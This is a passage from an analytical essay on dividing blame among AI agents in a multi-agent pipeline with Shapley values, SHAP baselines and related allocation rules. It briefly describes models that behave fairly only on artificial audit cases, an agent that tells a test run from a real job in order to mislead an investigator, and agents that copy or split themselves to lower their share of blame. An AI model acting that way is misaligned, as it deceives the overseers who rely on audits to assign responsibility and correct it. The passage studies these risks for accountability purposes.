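*Responsibility based allocation of cartel damages* (2023) starts from requirements of this kind, including that the split should not depend on the currency, and concludes that the Shapley value is the unique best way to divide compensation among members of a price-fixing cartel. That conclusion depends on the axioms. *Shapley Revisited* (2025), which studies how much each fact in a database contributes to the answer to a query, finds that the axioms do not single out the Shapley value when the answer isn't a number. Additivity makes sense for a loss in dollars, but if an outcome can only happen or not happen, adding two such outcomes doesn't usually produce another of the same kind, so additivity has little to apply to. Someone investigating which agents leaked a password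 would need a different argument for using Shapley shares.

### Different structures, same shares

Shapley shares can be the same whether or not each person's act was necessary for the harm. Two people each have a share of 1/2 if either could have caused the harm alone, and also if it took both of them. Ferey and Dehez adapt an example with three people from Jane Stapleton. A railway bridge collapses under 16 units of weight, and the train weighs 10. A leaves 6 units on the bridge, and B and C leave 3 each. A's load is enough to bring the bridge down, but it isn't necessary, because B's and C's loads together are also enough. A adds the whole harm in four of the six orders, so the shares are 2/3, 1/6 and 1/6. The polluters have the same shares, even though firm 1 could have saved the fish by acting lawfully and A could not have saved the bridge by leaving nothing on it.

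This follows from the formula. We can define a new game, called the *dual*, by measuring how much harm each group would have saved by switching back to its baseline, instead of how much it adds. An agent that adds 90,000 dollars in one order saves 90,000 in the reverse order, so its average over all orders is the same in both games. In the lost payment, K could have saved the money by itself, and R1 and R2 could have saved it only together. Those savings have the same structure as the loads on the bridge.

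Degrees of responsibility do distinguish these cases:

| Case | What was enough for the harm | But-for causes | Shapley shares | Degrees of responsibility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two fires | Either fire | None | 1/2, 1/2 | 1/2, 1/2 |
| Wet wood | Lightning and match together | Both | 1/2, 1/2 | 1, 1 |
| Paul's car | Any two people | None | 1/3 each | 1/2 each |
| Polluters | Firm 1 with either other firm | Firm 1 | 2/3, 1/6, 1/6 | 1, 1/2, 1/2 |
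| Bridge | A alone, or B with C | None | 2/3, 1/6, 1/6 | 1/2 each |

Degrees of responsibility can also fail to distinguish agents whose contributions differ. A, B and C all have degree 1/2 because removing one other load is enough to make any of them decisive, although A's load was enough on its own and B's was not. *Shapley Revisited* makes the same criticism using a database example in which one fact is enough for the answer and two others work only together. Chockler and Halpern acknowledge that when two people each have degree 1/2, the one who dumped 900 pounds intuitively seems more responsible. They also note that the only voter in an election and a winning voter in a 6–5 election both have degree 1, though the second may feel that his responsibility is more diffuse. They mention that such cases could possibly be distinguished by the Shapley value, which would give the only voter a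 share of 1 and each of the six winning voters a share of 1/6.

How much the duality matters depends on what the shares are for. If two parties have to split a bill, equal halves are reasonable whether either could have caused the harm alone or both were needed. But a company deciding which agent to fix needs to know whether fixing that agent alone would have prevented the loss, and it can't learn this from the Shapley share. Listing how much each agent adds to the loss when it joins all the others, next to its share, would provide that information. The amount is 90,000 dollars for K under the duty baseline, and it would be zero if K had been in A's position in the bridge case.

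### More blame for a better result

Companies may also want to use blame scores as penalties, to give agents or their makers a reason to improve. Triantafyllou and colleagues therefore propose *performance monotonicity*, which requires that an agent's blame not increase when only that agent changes its behavior and the team does at least as well as before. The Shapley value can violate this requirement when the baseline is the optimal act.

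They prove that no method can satisfy the requirement together with efficiency, symmetry and the null player axiom. Their proof uses an abstract game with two agents, which could describe an attempt to recover stolen money. A thief has taken 90,000 dollars, and each agent can ask the bank to get it back. A careful request recovers everything. A hasty request recovers 40,500 dollars and prevents any further recovery, whatever the other agent does.

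Suppose neither agent makes a request. Each could have recovered everything alone, so their positions are identical, and efficiency and symmetry require that each bear 45,000 dollars. Now suppose agent 1 makes a hasty request and agent 2 still does nothing. The loss falls to 49,500 dollars. Agent 2 could not have reduced it further because agent 1 had closed the case, so agent 2 is a null player and agent 1 bears the full 49,500. Agent 1 therefore bears 4,500 dollars more than if it had done nothing, even though its request nearly halved the loss.

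This assignment of blame is defensible as a judgment of what happened, because agent 1 did destroy the chance of a full recovery. Using it as a penalty would be perverse, though, since agent 1 would have been better off doing nothing. A careful request would have reduced its blame to zero, so the penalty is a danger to agents that learn by small improvements, not to those that can find the best act.

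Triantafyllou and colleagues also found the problem in a simulation where two agents steered one object across a grid. The first agent chose the moves and sometimes misjudged the dangerous squares. The second could override it but incurred a penalty for doing so. The second agent did best when its model of the first agent's behavior was accurate, but its Shapley blame was lowest when that model was inaccurate.

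One alternative is to blame each agent for the improvement it could have made alone. This satisfies performance monotonicity, but it has the same weakness as the but-for test. In a second simulation, four agents had to arrange themselves in a formation. The method assigned more total blame than the team's shortfall when a single agent could have fixed the formation, and no blame when fixing it required at least two agents.

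The *Banzhaf index*, which comes from the study of voting power, averages what an agent adds to each group of the other agents, weighting all groups equally. For two agents it equals the Shapley value, but for more the shares may not add up to the harm. For the lost payment under the duty baseline, K adds the loss to three of the four groups it could join, and each research agent adds it to one of four. K's share is therefore 67,500 dollars and each research agent's is 22,500, for a total of 112,500. The index doesn't satisfy performance monotonicity either.

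Triantafyllou and colleagues propose a method called *average participation*. For every group, it divides the improvement the group could have made equally among the members who matter in at least one group. It then averages over all the groups. In the recovery example, agent 1's blame now falls from 45,000 to 33,000 dollars when it makes the hasty request. But the method guarantees such a fall only if the change in behavior doesn't alter which agents matter. It can also leave part of the harm unassigned. For the lost payment, it assigns 30,000 dollars of the blame to K and about 17,100 each to R1 and R2, leaving the remaining 25,700 unassigned. Triantafyllou and colleagues acknowledge that penalties that are too low can encourage bad behavior.

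Uncertainty about how agents behave can also lower the total blame assigned. Triantafyllou and colleagues want a method never to blame an agent more just because the investigator doesn't know the agents' policies exactly. They call this *Blackstone consistency*, after the jurist William Blackstone's principle that it is better for ten guilty people to escape than for one innocent person to suffer. One way to achieve it is to give each agent the lowest share it has under any plausible set of policies. Suppose we know only that K passes between 40 and 60 percent of false numbers. Under the fresh-draw baseline, K's share is lowest at 60 percent, where it is 28,320 dollars, and each research agent's share is lowest at 40 percent, where it is 17,280 dollars. These shares total 62,880 dollars, compared with 73,800 if we assume that K passes exactly half.

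### Risks that no one could have avoided

*Counterfactual Reasoning for Causal Responsibility Attribution in Probabilistic Multi-Agent Systems* (Mu and Najib, 2026) uses Shapley shares for games in which both the agents' choices and the results can be random. It calculates a group's value by assuming that everyone outside the group does whatever minimises the chance of the harm.

In their example, two self-driving cars approach a snowy junction, and neither brakes, so they crash. Braking would have failed to stop car 1 with probability 0.2 and car 2 with probability 0.6. The probability of a crash is therefore 1 if neither car brakes, 0.6 if only car 2 brakes, 0.2 if only car 1 brakes, and 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.12 if both brake. From these values, car 1's Shapley share is 0.64 and car 2's is 0.24. The remaining 0.12 is assigned to neither car, because it is the probability that they would have crashed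 even if both had braked.

Car 1 bears more of the blame because its better brakes meant it could have done more to prevent the crash. This resembles the way the fresh-draw baseline tends to blame reliable agents, but it is easier to defend because Car 1 can escape all the blame by using its brakes, even if it then slides into the junction. An excellent checker that misses one forgery cannot escape blame this way under the fresh-draw baseline.

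Mu and Najib also study agents that subtract a penalty for their own responsibility from their rewards. In the two-car example, this penalty reflects the full effect of a car's choice on the chance of a crash if the other car brakes, but only part of it if the other car doesn't. When car 2 brakes, car 1 can cut the chance of a crash from 0.6 to 0.12 by braking too, and its responsibility falls by the same 0.48. When car 2 doesn't brake, car 1 can cut the chance by 0.8, from 1 to 0.2, but its responsibility falls by only 0.64.

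*Causation and the Incentives of Multiple Injurers* reaches a more favourable conclusion about Shapley shares than Triantafyllou and colleagues do. It finds that liability based on these shares gives injurers optimal incentives, because the victim is fully compensated. The conclusions may differ because the paper studies an equilibrium, where each injurer has already adjusted to the others. An agent in a chain often has to deal with a mistake that someone else has already made, and Shapley penalties are less reliable in that situation.

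Mu and Najib wrongly claim that an agent's responsibility can't fall when we broaden the description of an avoidable outcome to include more cases. Suppose R1 and R2 both send false reports, and the outcome is "both reports were false". Either agent could have prevented it, so each has a share of 1/2. The broader outcome "R1's report was false" depends only on R1, so R1's share rises to 1 and R2's falls to 0. Their proof shows that v(S) can't fall for any group, and they infer that the shares can't fall either, but a share depends on the differences between values. The same example refutes their claim that responsibility for two mutually exclusive outcomes adds up. An investigator using their method therefore can't assume that a broader description of the harm is the safe choice.

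### When the larger harm costs less

An agent may also be able to influence which harm occurs. Doron-Arad and Mossel (2026), in *It Pays to Brag?*, study the equivalent problem for credit. For example, a programmer can add a feature by using somebody else's library or by writing new code. The library would serve users better, but most of the credit would go to the people who wrote it. Doron-Arad and Mossel ask whether a fair rule for sharing credit can make the programmer prefer whichever version has the greater total value.

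If a rule for sharing credit looks only at the version of a program that the programmer chose, it can't always reward the programmer for choosing the better version. This holds for any such rule that satisfies efficiency, additivity and a form of the null player axiom under which a person who contributes nothing to any version gets nothing. Suppose one version is worth little and is entirely the programmer's work, while the other is worth far more and is entirely the library's. If credit depends only on the chosen version, the programmer gets a little credit for the poor version and none for the good one, and so picks the poor one. To reward the better choice, the rule would have to take account of the version not chosen.

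If a rule for assigning credit is efficient and additive and never gives anyone negative credit, it can't take the rejected version into account. We can split the table of values into one part for the chosen version and another for the rejected one. The rejected version's part contributes nothing to the actual total, so by efficiency the credits for it sum to zero, and since none can be negative, each is zero. By additivity, each person's credit is then the same as if the rejected version had never existed. Doron-Arad and Mossel prove this from a requirement weaker than additivity, so dropping additivity alone doesn't avoid the result. Adding symmetry to the original axioms leaves only one rule, the Shapley value of the chosen version.

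The argument also works for blame, with the incentive reversed. Suppose a coordinating agent can either handle a payment itself and carelessly lose 1,000 dollars, or pass the job to a payment agent that will carelessly lose 90,000 dollars. If passing on the job is within the coordinator's baseline, the coordinator is a null player in the larger loss. It bears 1,000 dollars if it does the job and nothing if it passes the job on, so it avoids blame by choosing the loss that is 90 times larger.

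The theorem applies to blame only if there is no harm when every agent is at baseline and harm never falls when another agent switches to its actual conduct. The lost payment meets both conditions under the duty baseline. But, as Doron-Arad and Mossel note, their result doesn't rule out using counterfactuals to define the values themselves, which is what a baseline does.

Suppose the coordinator's baseline is to handle the payment itself and lose 1,000 dollars, while the payment agent's baseline is to do its job properly. If the coordinator hands over the job and the payment agent loses 90,000 dollars, the Shapley shares are 44,000 for the coordinator and 45,000 for the payment agent, and the remaining 1,000 is assigned to nobody. If the coordinator does the work itself, it bears nothing, so it now has a good reason to choose the smaller loss. The theorem no longer applies, because there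 is a loss at baseline and handing the job to a careful payment agent would have reduced it.

The drawback is that the coordinator bears 44,000 dollars for delegating, even if it had every reason to trust the payment agent. Using the best available act as the baseline would also make v(S) depend on the rejected options, but then Triantafyllou and colleagues' impossibility result applies.

Doron-Arad and Mossel show that the incentives do align under a much cruder rule, which divides the total equally among everyone who could have affected the result under at least one option. Applied to blame, this rule makes each agent's share proportional to the total harm, so the coordinator would prefer the option with the smaller loss. But R1, R2 and K would each owe 30,000 dollars however much they contributed, and an agent that had no part in what happened would owe as much as the others if it could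 have added to the harm under an option nobody chose.

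## Lessons from explainable AI about Shapley baselines

Researchers in explainable AI, who try to make the outputs of machine-learning models understandable, have argued about Shapley baselines for years. They use Shapley values to divide a model's prediction among its inputs, such as a loan applicant's income and age. The inputs correspond to the agents and the prediction to the harm. Lundberg and Lee popularised the approach in 2017 under the name SHAP, and *Semiparametric Inference for Conditional Shapley Feature Importance* (2026) describes it as a default tool.

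Calculating an input's share requires knowing what the model would predict without it. But most models can't run with an input missing. A loan model needs some number for income, so removing an applicant's income means replacing it with another value, and someone has to choose a rule for picking that value.

### Three ways to fill a gap

Suppose a bank's model gives a payment a fraud score of 80 if the receiving account opened the same day and 0 otherwise. The model also receives a second input, whether this is a first payment (the payer had not paid the account before that day), but ignores it. Of 100 past payments, 50 were repeat payments to older accounts, 25 were first payments to older accounts, and 25 went to accounts that opened that day. Those last 25 were all first payments, since nobody can pay an account before it exists. The average score was 20. A new payment to an account that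 opened today scores 80.

A *fixed baseline* replaces missing inputs with the values from one chosen case. If that case is a repeat payment to an older account, which scores 0, we attribute all 80 points to the account's age and none to the payment history.

Under the *interventional* rule, we copy the missing inputs from a past payment picked at random and average the results over all the picks. With both inputs missing, the average score is 20. Filling in the account's age raises it to 80, and filling in the payment history doesn't change it, so the age's share is 60 and the history's is 0.

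Under the *conditional* rule, we average only over past payments that match the inputs we have kept. Half of the 50 first payments went to accounts that opened that day, so knowing that this is a first payment raises the expected score from 20 to 40. If we fill in the history first, it adds 20 points and the account's age then adds 40. If we fill in the age first, it adds 60 and the history adds nothing. Averaging the two orders gives shares of 50 for age and 10 for history.

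All of these are Shapley values. Shapley proved that only one formula satisfies his axioms once v(S) is known for every group, but the rule for missing inputs determines v(S). In *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation*, Sundararajan and Najmi (2020) therefore call the uniqueness result "inapplicable" as a reason to trust any one version. They prove a new uniqueness result for the fixed-baseline version by adding requirements, such as that switching a temperature input from Celsius to Fahrenheit must not change that input's share. But their theorem takes the baseline as given, and they acknowledge that sometimes there is no compelling reason to prefer one baseline to another. Likewise, the company can't use the axioms to decide whether K's share of the lost 90,000 dollars is 60,000 or zero.

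The name SHAP can refer to either the conditional or the interventional rule. Lundberg and Lee defined SHAP with the conditional rule, but their general-purpose algorithm in effect estimates the interventional one, as Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues (2020) point out in *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures*. Recent releases of widely used tools default to the interventional rule.

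### Credit for an input that the model ignores

The conditional rule gives the payment history 10 points, although the model never uses it. Sundararajan and Najmi found the same problem in a real dataset of 442 diabetes patients. Their model predicted how the disease would progress and ignored seven of its ten inputs, but the conditional rule gave credit to all seven. They warn that an auditor could wrongly conclude that a model relies on a forbidden input.

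Kumar and colleagues note that some researchers consider this an advantage. A lender's model might ignore race but use other inputs that stand in for it, and the conditional rule can reveal those stand-ins. A score of zero can therefore mean either that changing the input would not change the prediction or that knowing the input would not help predict it. *Null importance* (2026) makes the general point that the meaning of a zero depends entirely on the choice of v(S).

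For blame, only the effect of changing the act should count. Suppose a smaller chain has one research agent, no checker, and an archive agent that files a copy of each report. The research agent reports a thief's account number 20 percent of the time, and each false report loses 90,000 dollars, so the average loss is 18,000. A false number in either the report or the archive is enough to tell a reader that the money is gone. The conditional rule therefore splits the 72,000 dollars above the average loss equally, giving each agent 36,000 dollars of blame. The interventional rule assigns all 72,000 to the research agent, which is plainly better because changing the archived copy would not change the loss.

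The conditional rule also works badly when cases rarely repeat. Sundararajan and Najmi show that if each of a case's values appears nowhere else in the data, every input gets an equal share, whatever the model does, because fixing any one input leaves that case as the only match. Messages between language-model agents are usually unique, so an investigator who looked for past runs with exactly the same message would blame every agent equally.

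Avoiding the conditional rule doesn't guarantee sensible shares. Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva (2025), in *Towards Trustable SHAP Scores*, give an example with two independent inputs, for which the conditional and interventional rules agree. The model outputs 1 whenever the first input is 1. Otherwise it outputs 3/2 if the second input is 1 and −1/2 if it is 0. When both inputs are 1, the first guarantees the output, so the second has no effect. But the first input's share is 0, because setting it to 1 raises the average output by 1/4 if it is set before the second input and lowers it by 1/4 if it is set after. The second input's share is 1/4, because it would have affected the output if the first had been 0.

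Létoffé and colleagues attribute the problem to the choice of v(S), not to Shapley's formula, and propose other definitions of v(S). Like their second input, R2 still gets a share of the blame when its report arrives too late to trigger the payment. An investigator who finds a share of zero should also check whether large effects in opposite directions have cancelled out.

### Combinations that cannot occur

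Suppose the bank has a stricter model that gives a score of 80 only if the account opened today *and* this is a first payment. The two models give the same score to every possible payment, but two of the three rules produce different explanations for them.

| Rule for missing inputs | Original model: account's age | Original model: payment history | Stricter model: account's age | Stricter model: payment history |
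|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed baseline | 80 | 0 | 40 | 40 |
| Interventional | 60 | 0 | 40 | 20 |
| Conditional | 50 | 10 | 50 | 10 |

The fixed-baseline and interventional rules both test an impossible case, a repeat payment to an account that opened today. The original model scores it 80 and the stricter model scores it 0, and this difference changes the shares. Kumar and colleagues call the choice between conditional and interventional rules a "catch-22". The conditional rule requires a separate model of how the inputs are related, while the interventional rule depends on predictions for cases unlike anything in the training data.

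Kumar and colleagues describe work by Slack and colleagues, who exploited SHAP's use of artificial cases. Slack's team built models that discriminated against real people but behaved differently on the artificial cases, so the explanations looked fair. An agent that could tell a test run from a real job could mislead an investigator in the same way.

With agents, the equivalent of an impossible input is often a team that can't run. *HiveMind* (Xia, Wang and colleagues, 2025) calculates Shapley values for seven stock-trading agents: three analysts, three agents that turn the analyses into a market outlook, and a trader. Only 49 of the 128 possible groups contain the trader, at least one outlook agent and at least one analyst. The other 79 can't make a trade, so the method sets their value to zero without running them.

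This saves a lot of computing, and zero is a reasonable score for a team that never trades. But an agent's share then depends heavily on its position. Suppose all 49 working groups would have made the same loss. The trader's share would be 9/14 of it (about 64 percent), and each of the other six agents would have about 6 percent, however well or badly any of them worked. The trader gets most of the blame because nothing happens without it, as with a coordinator under the absence baseline.

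Drawing agents' reports independently also creates unrealistic combinations when the agents make the same mistakes. In the fresh-draw calculation for the lost payment, R1 and R2 each reported the thief's account 20 percent of the time, independently of each other. If they run on the same model and always make the same mistake, the chance of at least one false report is 20 percent instead of 36. The expected loss with everyone at baseline then falls from 16,200 dollars to 9,000. K's share falls from 35,400 to 33,000, and each research agent's rises from 19,200 to 24,000. An investigator who replaces both reports therefore has to redraw them together.

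Models often make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) finds that errors are more strongly correlated among accurate models, and among models from the same developer or with the same base architecture. In *Smart Alone, Blind Together*, Beaumaster and Schrater (2026) tested how often three observers running on the same model misread a teammate. The error rate was 32 percent for GPT-5.4-mini and 11 percent for Claude Opus 5.5, but all three observers were wrong 16 percent of the time with GPT-5.4-mini and 9 percent with Opus. So when one Opus observer was wrong, the other two usually were too, whereas with independent errors all three would have been wrong only 0.15 percent of the time.

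### Different baselines answer different questions

Changing the baseline can also turn credit into blame. Pliatsika's *We need to explain our explanations* gives the example of a student who received a B+. The student's work explains why the grade is so high when the baseline is students who failed, but why it is so low when the baseline is students who got an A+, so the signs of the shares reverse. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) reports a similar result for Integrated Gradients, a related method that adds up a model's sensitivity to each input along a path from the baseline to the actual case. For the same model and case, switching the baseline from all zeros to average values can reverse the sign for most inputs.

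The same thing can happen to K. It passes 50 of every 100 false account numbers. Compared with a typical checker, which passes 10, K adds 40 losses. Compared with a poor one that passes 70, it prevents 20. *Who Gets the Reward & Who Gets the Blame?* (2025) measures how much better a team performs with an agent present, and interprets a negative score to mean that the team does better without that agent. That is correct when the baseline is the agent's absence, but K's bad score against a typical checker doesn't mean that the company would be safer with no checker.

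Sarpong and Commey argue that sensitivity to the baseline is a defect only if researchers don't say which baseline they used, or claim that their result is the only correct one. Two methods that disagree may be making different comparisons.

A case study by Pliatsika supports this. A woman applies to audition for a survival show and gets a "no". Men with her muscle mass go on the waiting list, but women must also be above a certain height, and she isn't. When she is compared with all applicants, her muscle mass is the most important reason for the "no". Her agent wants to know why she didn't make the waiting list. When Pliatsika explains that outcome and compares her only with people on the list, muscle mass contributes nothing and gender is the main reason. Both explanations are valid, but only the second answers the agent's question, and someone who saw only the first might underestimate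 the discrimination.

Several researchers therefore want each explanation to come with a statement of how it was produced. Sarpong and Commey propose a ten-item checklist that covers the output being explained, what counts as one input, the baseline, the rule for missing inputs, the sampling method and any known weaknesses that apply. Pliatsika proposes a "Shapley Card" with similar entries, plus the explanation's purpose. *We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World* (2026) also calls for disclosure. A card for blame among agents would need to state what each agent does at baseline, whether the investigator redraws similar agents together, and what score a team gets if it can't run.

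Pliatsika considers the objection that the field should agree on one standard version because it would be easier to compare and understand. She replies that a standard version also fixes the question being answered, which may not be the one people need answered. This is a good argument against a universal default, but disclosure has limits too, because naming the baseline won't help readers who don't know why it matters. Kumar and colleagues cite a study in which many data scientists misunderstood what SHAP scores represent and still used them to decide whether a model was ready to deploy.

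### Where agents differ from inputs

Replacing one input to a model leaves the others unchanged. For example, a researcher can change an applicant's age without changing the applicant's income. Agents, however, respond to what other agents do. Suppose K would have objected if R1 and R2 had reported different numbers. If "acting as it did" means that K approves whatever it sees, K's share under the duty baseline is still 60,000 dollars. If it means that K follows its usual policy, a single false report no longer causes the loss, because K notices the mismatch and objects. The loss then requires all three agents to act as they did, so each one's share is 30,000 dollars.

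Agents can also pick up each other's mistakes during a job. *Counterfactual Graph for Multi-Agent LLM Calibration* (2026) finds that agents working in a chain or a debate are often more likely to succeed or fail together than agents answering separately. Testing R1 and R2 separately may therefore underestimate how often both would be wrong in the chain.

The other difference is that agents, unlike a model's input features, can have duties, or at least jobs that someone has given them. Sundararajan and Najmi suggest explaining a rejected loan with a baseline that has the same age as the applicant, so that the explanation covers only things the applicant could change. That baseline is right because it is useful to the applicant, who can ask for another explanation with a different baseline. The company and K's maker can't choose a baseline this way, because they have to agree on one division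 of the loss. They need a norm, such as the instructions the company gave K.

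## Redundant, duplicated and backup agents

Even if the company and K's maker agree on the duty baseline, K's share of the loss depends on how many research agents the company ran. K makes the same mistake in every case, but its Shapley share is 45,000 dollars when R1 is the only research agent, 60,000 with R1 and R2, and 81,000 with nine research agents that all report the thief's account.

### Duplicates, standbys and layers of checks

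A company might run extra agents to save time, to get a second opinion or in case one breaks down. R1 and R2 are duplicates that acted at the same time. A *standby* is an agent that acts only if another one doesn't. With layered checks, the harm gets through only if every check fails.

Suppose R2 were a standby that ran only if R1 sent nothing, and would also have reported the thief's account. R1 sent its false report, so R2 never ran. Under the absence baseline, R1 is not a but-for cause, because if it had sent nothing, R2 would have run and reported the same account. Under the duty baseline, R1 is a but-for cause, because it would have sent the right number and R2 would not have run. The Halpern–Pearl definition counts R1 as a cause under either baseline, because it lets us hold fixed the fact that R2 sent nothing.

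Shapley shares can be badly wrong when one agent is a standby for another. Under the absence baseline, the shares depend on what R2 is assumed to do when R1 is missing. If R2 stays silent, as it did in the recorded run, it never adds to the loss, and R1 bears all 90,000 dollars. If R2 follows its usual policy, it starts up and sends the false number, so each agent bears 45,000 dollars, even though R2 sent no report in the recorded run. The equal split shows that R2 has the same flaw as R1, which the company should want to know, but that is a strange reason to charge R2's maker for this payment.

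Suppose two checkers, K1 and K2, both approved the false number. Either could have stopped the payment by objecting, so both are but-for causes under the duty baseline. The same would be true of ten checkers.

One failed safeguard can also hide another mistake. In an example from *Causation and the Incentives of Multiple Injurers*, a doctor prescribes the wrong drug and a nurse forgets to give it. The patient gets worse for lack of treatment, but the drug would have been fatal. If we score the lack of treatment as a harm of 1 and death as 10, the doctor's Shapley share is 5 and the nurse's is −4. The shares add up to the actual harm, and the nurse's is negative because the lapse saved the patient's life. However, a negative share would reward the nurse for forgetting a prescription, which few hospitals would want to do.

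### What happens as copies are added

Suppose n research agents all report the thief's account and one checker, K, misses it. Under the duty baseline, K is the only but-for cause whenever n is at least 2, and its degree of responsibility is 1. A research agent becomes decisive only after the other n − 1 have changed their reports, so its degree is 1/n.

In the Shapley calculation, K adds the whole loss unless it switches first, which happens in one of every n + 1 orders, so K's share is n/(n + 1). The remaining 1/(n + 1) is divided equally among the n research agents, so each has a share of 1/(n(n + 1)).

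With one research agent and m checkers, the loss occurs only if all of them fail. Whichever agent switches last adds the whole loss, so each agent's share is 1/(m + 1). With n research agents and m checkers, a research agent adds the loss only when every checker switches before any research agent does, which has probability n!m!/(n + m)!. The table gives the results for the 90,000 dollar loss.

| Research agents | Checkers | But-for causes | Degree of each research agent | Degree of each checker | Share of each research agent | Share of each checker |
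|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | Both | 1 | 1 | 45,000 | 45,000 |
| 2 | 1 | The checker | 1/2 | 1 | 15,000 | 60,000 |
| 9 | 1 | The checker | 1/9 | 1 | 1,000 | 81,000 |
| 1 | 2 | All three | 1 | 1 | 30,000 | 30,000 |
| 1 | 9 | All ten | 1 | 1 | 9,000 | 9,000 |
| 2 | 2 | Both checkers | 1/2 | 1 | 7,500 | 37,500 |

Under the NESS test, every agent in every row is a cause.

As more research agents make the mistake, their combined Shapley share falls from 45,000 dollars to 9,000, and K's share rises. There is some reason to blame K more when it has more research agents to check, because correcting one of nine reports would have achieved nothing, whereas one objection from K would have saved the money. But correcting one of two reports would also have achieved nothing, and K's share keeps rising beyond two research agents.

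The copies also made the loss more likely. If each research agent independently reports the thief's account 20 percent of the time, the chance of at least one false report is 20 percent with one agent and 87 percent with nine. The company increased its own risk by adding agents, but the formula assigns most of the resulting loss to K's maker.

Failed checkers help R1's maker in the same way. R1's share falls from 45,000 dollars to 9,000 if the company buys nine bad checkers instead of one. R1's degree of responsibility stays at 1, which seems to better describe an agent that could have prevented the loss by reporting the right number.

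Under the absence baseline, K's share is zero however many research agents there are, and each of the n research agents has a share of 1/n. But once there are two or more research agents, none of them counts as a cause under the but-for test. *Causation and the Incentives of Multiple Injurers* shows that under this test it can be an equilibrium for everyone to be careless, since each injurer can argue that the others would have caused the harm anyway. There is also an equilibrium in which everyone takes care. The careless equilibrium can arise only when the injurers' separate contributions, each measured with the others in place, add up to less than the total harm, as with two fires or two false reports.

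### Copying yourself and using false names

Game theorists have studied copying mainly as a way to claim more credit. Han, Wooldridge and colleagues (2020), in *Replication Robust Payoff Allocation in Submodular Cooperative Games*, consider a player that copies its resources and acts under several identities. In their games, a player adds less to a group as the group grows, and a second copy adds nothing to a group that has the first. They prove that a player that copies itself once never lowers its total Shapley share, and often raises it.

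In their three-player example, one player adds 3 on average if it comes first, 2 if it comes second and 1 if it comes last. Its share is the average of these, 2. If the player has a copy, only whichever of the two comes first adds anything, and that one tends to come earlier than a single player would. The weights on 3, 2 and 1 change from a third each to 1/2, 1/3 and 1/6, so the combined share of the player and its copy rises to 7/3.

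The same change in weights has the opposite effect on the lost payment under the duty baseline. A research agent adds nothing if it comes before K and the whole loss if it comes after, so arriving early reduces its share. When R1 is the only research agent, copying it cuts the research agents' total from 1/2 to 1/3. Under the absence baseline, the first research agent to arrive adds the whole loss. If R1's maker runs a second copy alongside R2, the maker's total rises from 45,000 dollars to 60,000. So whether copying avoids blame depends on the baseline.

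Han and colleagues call a rule *replication robust* if copying never raises a player's total. Such a rule stops players from copying themselves to gain credit, but it can still let them copy themselves to reduce their blame. Leave-one-out is replication robust because a single copy reduces the player's total to zero. Under the Banzhaf index, the first copy leaves the total unchanged, but later copies lower it. Nine copies of R1 would together bear about 1,600 dollars of the loss under the Banzhaf index, compared with 9,000 under the Shapley value.

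An agent can also split its existing voting weight among *false names*. *False-Name Manipulations in Weighted Voting Games* (Aziz, Bachrach and colleagues, 2014) studies votes in which each player has a weight and a group wins if its total weight reaches a quota. The payment program would work this way if it added up the agents' confidence scores. Suppose three agents each give the thief's account 2 points, and one of them splits into two agents that give 1 point each. If the program requires 6 points, the split raises that agent's combined share of the blame from 1/3 to 1/2. If it requires 5, the share falls to 1/6, and if it requires 4, the share stays at 1/3.

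Splitting in two can at most double a player's share, but it can cut the share by a factor that grows in proportion to the number of players. Aziz and colleagues also prove that it is NP-hard to tell whether a player can gain by splitting. This offers little protection against agents that split to reduce their blame, because the proof concerns players who want a larger share, and the problem becomes easy when the weights are small numbers. *Worst-case Bounds on Power vs. Proportion in Weighted Voting Games* (2021) allows several large players to split at once and proves that their combined share can't exceed twice their proportion of the total weight. It only conjectures a limit on how far splitting can reduce their share, which is the more important limit for blame.

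### Grouping the copies

One remedy is to treat copies as a group rather than as separate players. In 1977 Guillermo Owen extended the Shapley value to games whose players belong to known groups. The *Owen value* first divides the total among the groups, as if each were one player, and then divides each group's share among its members. Equivalently, it averages each player's marginal contribution over only the orders in which the members of each group are consecutive.

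If the research agents form one group and K is on its own, K comes after all of them in half of the orders and before all of them in the other half. K's share is therefore 1/2 however many copies there are, and each of the n research agents has 1/(2n). With nine research agents, K bears 45,000 dollars and each copy bears 5,000. Grouping m failed checkers likewise gives 1/2 to R1 and 1/(2m) to each checker.

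The difficulty is choosing the groups. R1 and R2 do the same job, which is a reason to group them. But if R1 and K come from the same maker, R2's maker could propose grouping R1 with K, arguing that one firm answers for both.

| Groups | K | R1 | R2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60,000 | 15,000 | 15,000 |
| R1 with R2 | 45,000 | 22,500 | 22,500 |
| R1 with K | 67,500 | 22,500 | 0 |

Grouping R1 with K removes all of R2's blame, even though R2's conduct hasn't changed. R2 adds the loss only if it switches after K and before R1, which is impossible when K and R1 must be adjacent in the order.

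Lee, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Faithful Group Shapley Value*, found a related problem in paying people for data used to train models. The usual method treats each supplier as one player, whatever the size of its dataset. A supplier can then split its data among shell companies and collect more in total, provided that the benefit of extra data diminishes in a particular way. The other suppliers get less even though their data hasn't changed.

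Lee and colleagues therefore require that a group's value not depend on how everyone else is grouped. They prove that the only rule satisfying both this requirement and their versions of Shapley's axioms is to add up the individual Shapley values of a group's members. For nine research agents, that sum is 9,000 dollars, which leaves K with 81,000 again. The rule protects a supplier whose rivals relabel a fixed set of data, but it doesn't protect K, because the set of agents has grown.

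So an investigator can't adopt their requirement and also keep the protection that the Owen value gives K. The Owen value seems the better choice if the groups follow decisions that someone made before the loss. If the company ordered nine instances of one product to do one job, which the order form would show, it is reasonable to treat them as one participant. The case for grouping R1 and R2 is much less clear if they run on the same model but have different instructions and tools.

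### One model or two agents?

Suppose R1 and R2 are copies of one model that misreads a certain kind of invoice. If the model had read the invoice correctly, both reports would have been right and the company would have kept its money. The model's flaw is therefore a but-for cause of the loss, even though neither report is one on its own.

If we divide the loss between the model and K under the duty baseline, each bears 45,000 dollars, the same as when we group the copies. But the argument for treating them as one is stronger here because an engineer can test whether replacing the model changes both reports.

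Running the copies repeatedly on the same set of invoices would show whether they share a flaw. Suppose each copy gets 20 percent of the invoices wrong. If they always fail on the same ones, the mistakes have a common source. If they fail together on only 4 percent, their mistakes are independent, and it makes sense to count them as two agents despite the shared model. The common source may also be the document itself, such as a forgery that would fool any model. The engineer could check this by giving the same document to a different model.

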